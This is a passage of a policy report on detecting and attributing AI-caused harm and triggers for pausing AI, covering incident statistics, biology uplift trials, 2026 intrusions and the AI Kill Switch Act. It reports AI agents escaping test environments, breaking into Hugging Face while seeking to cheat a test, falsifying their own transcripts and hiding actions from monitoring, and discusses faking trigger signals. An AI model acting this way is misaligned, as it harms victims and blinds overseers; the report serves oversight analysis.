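A rate also needs a sensible denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the amount of harm with how much people use the AI systems, to separate systems that have become more harmful from those that have become more popular. If use doubles and incidents rise by half, the harm per use has fallen by a quarter. That would be reassuring about the product, but the number of victims has still risen by half, and someone deciding on a pause would need to know both figures.

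### Setting off the trigger on purpose

A trigger that pauses AI gives people a reason to manipulate the readings. An activist might want to stop AI, a company to halt a competitor, and a government to slow down a rival country. There appears to be no published study of this risk for AI triggers. Some of the series described so far would be much easier to fake than others.

Traffic to decoy machines is probably the easiest to inflate, since a dozen internet addresses produced all the attacks on the OpenEMR decoys. Leak-site counts are also vulnerable, because the gangs write the listings themselves and already exaggerate. Hospital admissions and verified financial losses would be much harder to fake. The signals that are easiest to fake are among the fastest to arrive, so a trigger based only on verified damage would be safer from fraud but slower.

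Publishing the threshold makes manipulation even easier. If there are 950 ransomware claims and the threshold is 1,000, anyone can work out that inventing 50 victims would be enough. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent this, but then nobody outside the government could check whether officials had followed their own rule. It might be better to let the fast signals start an investigation and require some verified damage before a pause.

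That would not deter someone willing to cause real damage. An attacker who wanted AI stopped could carry out a wave of ordinary computer break-ins without using AI, and the readings would correctly show a surge in attacks.

Gomez and colleagues leave the perpetrator's intent out of their criteria. They argue that investigators can rarely establish it early, and note that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent makes sense for an outbreak, because patients need the same care either way. It suits a pause on AI less well, because pausing AI does nothing about an attack that someone staged without it.

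### Harm that rises too slowly to notice

A baseline built from recent readings rises with the harm. Suppose ransomware damage grows by 1 percent a week, or 68 percent a year. Officials compare each week with the average of the previous four, and the standard deviation is 10 percent of that baseline. Each new reading is only about 2.5 percent above the baseline, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

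With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, SAS's table shows that CUSUM takes an average of 142 readings to detect a rise that small. At one reading a week, that is about two years and nine months, by which time the damage has roughly quadrupled. This calculation ignores noise in the baseline itself. If officials had kept the baseline fixed at its level before the rise began, the alarm would have come within about 15 weeks, when damage was up by about 16 percent.

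Some disease-monitoring systems leave a gap between the baseline and the current reading, but a gap of two days helps little if the rise takes months.

Regular updates to the baseline can make the problem worse. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds and baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as a model update. They also want monitors to document how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate. Recalibration limits false alarms when use of a system grows or reporting changes. But if officials reset the baseline every quarter, they also treat any increase in harm during that quarter as normal.

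A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Claimed ransomware victims rose by 50 to 78 percent in a year, depending on who counted, so a trigger tied to the 2025 level might now be firing constantly. Officials could run two triggers at once. One would compare each reading with recent weeks to catch a sudden surge. The other would fire when total harm passed a ceiling, which officials could raise only by a public decision with stated reasons.

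## How can a harm be linked to an AI system?

To link a harm to an AI system, investigators have to answer four questions, each usually harder than the one before. Records can settle the first three, if someone kept them and will share them, but not the fourth, which is about something that never happened.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Who can get the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI? | Prompts in malicious code, chats on a seized device | Victims and security firms (code), police (devices) |
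| Which model? | A model's name in the code, an AI company's logs | Victims and security firms (code), the AI company (logs) |
| Whose account or agent? | Access keys, login records, billing records | AI companies, cloud providers, payment firms, police with a court order |
| Would the harm have happened without AI? | Experiments, comparisons with similar cases | Researchers |

### Evidence at the scene

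Victims get their best evidence when malware queries an AI model while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a program called LameHug that contained prompts instead of the prewritten commands found in ordinary malware. It sent the prompts to a Qwen model on Hugging Face's servers and ran the commands that came back. Anyone with a copy of LameHug could read the prompts and the model's name, which answers the first two questions.

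A program like this usually needs an access key, a kind of password that lets software use a company's model. The company can look up which account the key belongs to. But criminals steal keys, so the account holder may be another victim.

Most AI help leaves no such trace. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a script and then runs it on a hospital's server, the hospital finds only the script. Its style may suggest that AI wrote it. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) gave the example of misplaced emojis in a system's health checks. But programmers now write a lot of ordinary software with AI, so the criminal may have copied an AI-written script from a public website.

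Police can answer the first three questions at once with a seized phone or laptop, because it may contain both the suspect's conversations with a chatbot and the login for the account. But they need a suspect first. In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police quickly identified him and announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, in which case he might well have planned the attack without it.

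### Logs, bills and network traffic

The company that runs a hosted model can best answer the first three questions, because its logs can record the time, the account and the model's answer for each request. However, some companies let business customers turn this logging off, according to Bollinger and colleagues. Other customers build the model into their own products. For example, a medical-records firm might sell hospitals an assistant that runs on another company's model. The AI company would see that a request came from the records firm's account, but only the records firm could tell which hospital had sent it.

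Billing records show who paid for a model or a server and when, but not what the customer did with it. The customer may also have paid with a stolen card.

Network traffic can show that a computer contacted an AI company's servers. The contents are encrypted, so an internet provider could see the connection but not the question or the answer. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring this traffic was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Only a few companies have enough computing power to run the most capable models for many customers, so an AI agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting one of those companies' servers.

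Traffic to an AI company's servers is less useful for linking a particular attack to AI. It passes between the attacker and the company, so the victim never sees it unless the attack program calls the model from the victim's own machine, as LameHug did. Millions of people also contact the same servers every day for ordinary work, so an internet provider would need some other reason to suspect one of them.

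Records are also deleted over time, so the longer investigators take to find a suspect, the less they can expect to find in an AI company's logs. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the technical literature describes which traces an AI agent can produce, but not how long those traces are kept.

### What is lost with open-weight models

Besides the missing logs, there is no bill and no traffic to an AI company's servers when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Bollinger and colleagues describe the traces visible from outside as close to zero. The evidence is on the computer itself, which investigators have to find and seize. If the attacker rents servers instead, the cloud provider will have billing records for the hardware, but these don't show which model ran on it.

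Criminals also have a reason to prefer these models. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of open-weight model files modified to weaken their safety training. The modified models complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models. People had downloaded the modified versions about 43 million times.

Several experts interviewed in the study thought the danger was limited for now because models small enough to run on a home computer reason poorly. That may be true of a single laptop, but a gang with stolen money can rent more computing power.

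### What outsiders can detect

Bollinger and colleagues studied how much people outside the AI companies could detect using open-source intelligence, the analysis of information that anyone can collect without covert access or special legal powers. They looked at AI systems acting outside human control and excluded criminals who use AI as a tool. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 14 practitioners, they rated 12 traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would help with detection.

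| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the goal needs | High | High |
| Traffic to AI companies' servers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other servers | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
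| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security of software vendors | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up servers and domains | Medium | Medium |
| Strange chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Nonstop or inhumanly fast activity | Medium | Low |

Transcripts of chatbot conversations are useful partly because they involve AI from the start, and the people who post them usually know which chatbot they were using. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, analysed more than 183,000 such transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. But a transcript mainly records how a chatbot behaved, whereas investigators who start from a surge in harm can see the damage but not what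 caused it.

Inhuman pace is the weakest of the 12 traces because it is easy to fake. One AI agent worked on a public code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but its operator could have told it to work only during office hours. All three experts the researchers interviewed about behaviour doubted that timing was reliable, and one noted that attackers have long randomised their timing to avoid detection. A fast pace also doesn't distinguish AI from older software, since criminals were using simple scripts to try thousands of passwords a minute long before chatbots existed.

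The same three experts thought excessive thoroughness was the best clue. A human attacker usually does the minimum. One expert said that a person might disguise a single function in a program, whereas an AI agent might disguise the entire program to a standard normally expected of a state's hackers. But a state's hackers might also have done it. And if a human criminal told an AI model to disguise the whole program, the result would look the same, so this clue is better evidence that AI took part than that it acted on its own.

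The ratings are expert opinion, and nobody had validated the methods on real incidents. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there had been no confirmed incidents of the kind they were looking for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, which could provide a first test. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger's team doubted the whole approach, arguing that it would be "futile" to try to tell agents from people by technical traces because agents increasingly use the same devices and channels.

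### Developers see the use and victims see the harm

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for a program that tries passwords on the login pages of 40 clinics. He says the clinics have hired him to test their security. The AI company can see the request and the account, but can't tell whether the clinics agreed to the test. Two weeks later, some of the clinics find their files locked. Those clinics can see the damage and perhaps the program, but can't tell who or what wrote it.

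A clinic hit by a cyberattack could try to link it to an AI system by sending the attacker's program to an AI company, along with the time of the attack and the internet addresses involved. The company could search its logs for matching code or the clinic's name. But the clinic doesn't know which AI company to ask, or whether to ask one at all. If the attacker split the work among three companies' models, each company might find only a harmless-looking piece.

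Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about AI incidents in general. Signs of trouble can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build on a model, and no single organisation sees them all.

Victims and AI companies both have little reason to share what they know. A clinic that reports a breach may face lawsuits, and an AI company that searches its customers' conversations may lose their trust. One practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues considered voluntary data-sharing "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would get data shared.

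### How much of a surge did AI cause?

Officials considering a pause may care more about how much of a surge AI caused than about any single attack. Suppose a country expects 1,000 ransomware incidents in a quarter and gets 1,500, an excess of 500. Investigators then examine a representative sample of the 1,500 and find signs of AI use in 10 percent of it. That suggests AI was used in 150 incidents, but neither this number nor the excess of 500 measures the harm that AI caused.

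The excess of 500 includes any increase from other causes, such as a new gang or a flaw in a popular product. It could also understate AI's effect. If criminals were already using AI in earlier quarters, the baseline of 1,000 includes some of the harm it causes. And if police broke up a large gang that quarter, the drop in that gang's attacks would hide part of any rise due to AI.

The 150 could be wrong in either direction too. Some of those criminals would have succeeded without AI. Other criminals used AI and left no sign of it, so if investigators recognise only half the cases, the real number of incidents involving AI is 300. AI may also have found a flaw that other criminals then exploited by hand, and those attacks would show no AI use. The 10 percent is also uncertain. If it came from 20 cases in a sample of 200, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 15 percent, or about 100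 to 225 incidents.

Suppose that, for every successful attack these criminals would have carried out without AI, they carry out *R* with it. Then

share of AI-assisted incidents that AI caused = (*R* − 1) / *R*

| *R* | Caused by AI, if 150 incidents involved it | Caused by AI, if 300 incidents involved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 150 |
| 4 | 113 | 225 |

So the same surge could contain no incidents caused by AI, or more than 200. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of *R* for ransomware.

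The 10 percent figure would also be hard to obtain at the moment. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that the teams who respond to intrusions don't record whether AI was involved, because knowing this doesn't help them stop the breach. AI companies could count the criminals they catch, but that sample would be unrepresentative because it would leave out everyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one.

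A comparison group could help. Suppose the 1,000 expected incidents consist of 600 of a type that AI can help carry out and 400 of a type where it is little use, such as break-ins using passwords bought from a corrupt employee. The first type rises to 1,000. The second rises by 25 percent, to 500, presumably for reasons unrelated to AI. If the first type had also grown by 25 percent, it would have reached 750, so the other 250 incidents are a reasonable estimate of the harm AI caused.

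This estimate depends on the two types being alike in everything except AI. It would be too high if a new flaw affected only the first type, or if criminals gave up bribing employees because AI had made the other method easier.

A staggered release could provide stronger evidence. Suppose a company releases a model in some countries in March and in others in June. If a harm rises in the first group in March and in the second group only in June, few other explanations would fit both dates. This method would work best for harms where the user and the victim live in the same country, such as psychological damage from chatbots. It would work badly for ransomware, since gangs attack across borders and can disguise which country they connect from.

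Researchers can make the same comparison in reverse when a model becomes unavailable. When Anthropic withdrew two of its models for 19 days in June 2026, researchers could in principle have looked for a dip in attacks. But criminals could have switched to other models, and leak sites name victims weeks after the break-in, so the lack of a dip would have been weak evidence that the models had played no part in the attacks.

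### Experiments in biology

In biology, researchers can estimate something like *R* by giving some people AI and others none. The largest such experiment so far in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

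Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half had only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

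Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

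The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, mainly because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial doesn't show whether AI would help someone obtain them.

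Participants used models that are now old, mostly ones such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. They reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, which suggested that participants lacked practical skill. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so up to 41 percent of those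 with a workable plan succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Studies of computer-based tasks find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But answering questions correctly is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts AI as real help only if it improves a beginner's practical skills enough for them to perform a complex task competently.

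### Why weak evidence of help makes attribution harder

Suppose a beginner causes an outbreak, and police find conversations about virology with a chatbot on his laptop. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely, the trial's pooled estimate, the formula above gives a 30 percent chance that he would have failed without it. That chance rises to 62 percent at the top of the estimate's range, 2.62, while at the bottom of the range AI made success less likely. The chance exceeds 50 percent only if AI more than doubled the likelihood of success (*R* > 2), and the trial doesn't establish whether it did.

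Supporters of a pause could cite the computer-based studies to argue that AI made a great difference, while opponents could cite the laboratory trial to argue that it made almost none.

Even much stronger laboratory results might not show whether AI contributed to a particular outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a repeat of the trial in which AI made people five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If AI were responsible for the whole increase, half of such outbreaks would still have happened without it.

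The suspect's conversations with the model would show what he asked and what it answered, but not whether he followed the advice or whether it worked. In the trial, researchers had complete transcripts, the participants' notebooks and a comparison group, yet the corrected account of one task still came out more than a year after the experiment ended. After a real outbreak, investigators would first have to establish that someone caused it and identify that person, and by then they might have only a single suspect's partly deleted chat history to examine.

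## How long did it take to trace known intrusions to AI systems?

In the best-documented case, it took nine days from the first break-in to discover whose AI agents were responsible. In several other cases from 2026, it took between about six weeks and several months. These cases include only intrusions that were eventually traced, so the typical lag is probably longer.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

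Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents in the test, which act on their own over many steps, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

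| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off. Staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue | −14 |
| 5 July | A second alert. Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down | −6 |
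| 7 July | The tests resume | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 July | The break-in ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent, model unknown | 5 |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI, which starts stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models did it | 10 |
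| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a wider training pause | 38 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so Monday 13 July at the earliest. The agents had been inside its systems since Saturday 11 July. Weekend alerts had probably gone unanswered, because the fixes the company announced included making serious alerts reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

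By 16 July Hugging Face also knew that the attacker was an AI agent, because it had found thousands of automated actions spread over many short-lived computing environments. It later recovered logs that the agent had left on one of the machines it used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions, which investigators matched against Hugging Face's records. They used AI to do in hours what would normally take days. The hosted models they tried first refused to help because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

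Hugging Face could not tell from any of this which model it was dealing with, and it found out through OpenAI almost by accident. The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because its attacker had stolen them, and that its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

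The victim's records showed that AI was involved, and comparing both companies' records showed whose AI it was. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether it could have told that the server belonged to OpenAI.

The link could easily have taken longer to find. The investigation started because the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems set off an alert. That attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and without the alert OpenAI might not have looked. OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

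The break-in could also have been linked to an AI system much sooner. OpenAI had evidence of agents misbehaving more than six weeks beforehand, and it concedes that some of those signals could have led to an earlier response. It later ran the monitoring software from its commercial products on a set of records from the incident, and the software flagged many of the dangerous actions. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they would have acted 14 days before Hugging Face was harmed, which is earlier than any signal based on harm could have appeared.

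OpenAI's account of its own response has had little outside checking. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI for Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, but the company's investigation was outside their scope.

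Their work also shows the limits of a developer's records. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the team checked contained small falsified passages. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

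### Cases that AI companies found themselves

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent got past the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files, though investigators found no patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days after the access, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

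Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it probably found the Medicare case through this review. If so, the agent's logs had contained the evidence since June, but nobody had a reason to read them.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. If the oldest breach happened in April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to review its old tests.

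Less is public about intrusions in May that involved Google's Gemini models. Confirmation came only in September, three to five months later, though somebody may have known privately well before then.

Unlike these three cases, the GTG-1002 intrusions involved deliberate use of AI. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic noticed suspicious use in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. It did not say how long the group had been active before it noticed, so we don't know how long detection took.

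The GTG-1002 case is the best example of a developer's monitoring working as intended. Anthropic could act within days because it already knew which model and accounts were involved, and it could stop the group without pausing the model for other users.

### Cases that others uncovered

In autumn 2026, several cases came to light without help from an AI company's logs. WorkOS, a US software company, lost customer data to an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished. WorkOS learned that an AI was involved because a security researcher came forward to say his tool had escaped from a test. The company and an outside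 forensics firm then checked his evidence, which a criminal would not have volunteered.

In another case, a careless attacker left more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent at work in an unprotected folder online. Malbear Labs, a security research group, found them while searching the internet for such folders. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model and had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre. Malbear published its findings on 8 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Malbear did not report whether all 13 were breached or whether it had checked the agent's claims with any victim.

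Gambit Security also relied on material recovered from an attacker. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government bodies for about seven weeks. The firm disclosed the case in late February 2026.

In mid-November, Google's security analysts reported what they called the first fully automated cyberattack. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article, Russian-speaking hackers set up agents that attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. The summary gives no date for the start of the attacks.

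Investigators sometimes suspect AI but never identify a system. The Russian security firm Positive Technologies concluded that AI agents had probably carried out an entire attack on a Russian company. НСН's *ИИ впервые провел успешную кибератаку на российскую компанию* reports that about three hours passed between the break-in and the theft of confidential data. The firm based its conclusion on that speed and on how the attacker tried several routes at once and corrected mistakes almost immediately. The experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues doubted that speed was a reliable clue, so this case is much weaker evidence than one with transcripts.

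The evidence for an even faster attack is weaker still. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that AI agents had robbed one of his customers, which he didn't name, and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his account.

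In two further cases, the organisation under attack or its regulator identified an AI agent. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an agent had allegedly reached personal data. It was the first such report the agency had received, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent seeking its cloud passwords, and that related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies.

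### The lags compared

The next table shows the time from the start of the harm to the identification of an AI system. For the Anthropic and Gemini cases, it uses the date of disclosure or confirmation because the date of internal discovery is not public.

| Case | Harm began | AI system identified | Lag | What revealed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | September 2025 | Unknown | Developer's records |
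| Mexican government | Unknown | By late February 2026 | Unknown | Attacker's files |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Up to 4 months | Probably developer's records |
| Gemini | May 2026 | By September | 3 to 5 months | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 44 to 74 days | Probably developer's records |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days | Victim's records, then both companies' |
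| WorkOS | 25 October 2026 | After 30 October | More than 5 days | The tool's user |
| European telecom | Unknown | By 8 November 2026 | Unknown | Attacker's files |
| Russian company | Unknown | Not identified | No end date | Speed and behaviour |

Hugging Face detected the damage within about two to five days, and attribution took another four to seven. In the Medicare portal case, by contrast, nearly all the delay came before detection. Attribution then took almost no time, because OpenAI knew whose agent it was once it looked at the agent's activity.

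Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It employs AI specialists, recovered the attacker's logs, and could run a large model on its own computers, none of which a small clinic could do. In the invented clinic example at the start, investigators took 29 days to find that a gang was using AI and to identify the system. That looks neither unusually slow nor fast compared with the measured cases.

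In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, no person was trying to break in, so investigators did not have to ask whether the attack would have happened without AI. They do have to ask this when a person directs the agent, as in the Mexican case.

### Would any national statistic have moved?

The known intrusions traced to AI systems would almost certainly not have stood out as a surge in cyberattacks. The 2026 disclosures in the table with a published number of victims add up to at most 30 organisations, assuming all 14 in the telecom case were breached. By Comparitech's count, ransomware gangs claimed an average of 37 victims a day in November.

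Most of these victims would not have appeared in the ransomware series, because no gang was demanding money from them. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and thousands of actions, but it would count as one incident in a register. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police.

A measure of severity might have picked up the Mexican case. The attacker reached about 195 million records at the tax authority, so a national count of stolen records would have jumped, but the jump would not have shown that AI was involved. The Spanish report might be more useful in the long run, because a regulator that records AI involvement in every breach could eventually build a baseline. At present that baseline would contain only one case.

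A trigger based on national counts would therefore have missed all these intrusions. A trigger based on a single serious case could have responded to Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. That was three days after the break-in ended, but three days before agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems.

### Only traced cases have a lag

The table can include only intrusions that somebody linked to AI or suspected of involving it. If a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers and leaves no files behind, investigators may record the intrusion as an ordinary break-in.

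The average lag among traced intrusions is misleading because it leaves out those that are never traced to AI. Suppose that 100 intrusions use AI and investigators eventually trace 20 of them, half within 30 days. The median lag among the traced cases is 30 days, but only ten of the 100 have been traced by then. The median for all 100 has no finite value, because more than half are never traced.

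Recent cases add a further bias towards short lags, because by early December only the autumn cases with short lags could have become public. If an agent broke into a government website on 15 October and the government waited as long as Australia's did to hear about it, it would learn of the intrusion on 7 January.

AI companies also know of many more incidents than they describe in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these incidents may have been trivial. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

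The known cases may also be unusually easy to trace. Several involved a company's own agents during tests, which the company logs, and the agents had no human accomplice to destroy the evidence. OpenAI still took at least six weeks to learn about the Medicare case, so cases involving criminals may take even longer to trace.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

A bill in Congress followed the Hugging Face attack, but the companies decided on these pauses themselves.

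| Company | What it stopped | Stated reason | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test behind the Hugging Face attack, then all training and use of the main model involved | The attack | From 20 July (test) and 25 July (model) |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Response to the attack | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Improving security and alignment | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
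| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, which the Press Trust of India gives as the date of the escape. OpenAI could react on the same day because the evidence came from its own systems and it was clear whose model was responsible.

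Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitoring. This is a fairly modest standard, since harder routes may remain.

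OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell that the pause was over. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of the weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

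None of these pauses seems to have interrupted a service customers were using. The pauses suited the problem, because the agents had escaped during tests and training. Stopping a gang from misusing a public model would require a different kind of pause, and the companies' actions in 2026 offer little evidence of how quickly they would order one.

OpenAI now plans to write its own triggers. In its technical report, it promises to define severity levels for behaviour such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission, with a set response for each level, and to clarify who may pause or end the activity. All of its examples are developer-side signals. Hugging Face's public announcement would not have matched any of them, although it described an attack by OpenAI's own agents four days before OpenAI knew.

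## What proof of harm do current laws and bills require before AI is halted?

California and New York require AI companies to report certain serious harms, but neither state can order a halt in response. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the federal government do so, but only after officials find that a particular company's AI has been involved in an incident. European Union (EU) regulators can restrict a model with less proof, but they also need to know which model to restrict.

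The US government has already made a company withdraw models without proving any harm. In June 2026, it used export controls to tell Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, so that it would identify software flaws and show how to exploit them. The government did not have to show that an attacker had used this weakness.

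### Which incidents the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes open weights and earns little from them would not be covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through CISA, which could revise the definitions every year.

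Any of the following counts as a "covered incident", provided it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
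- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

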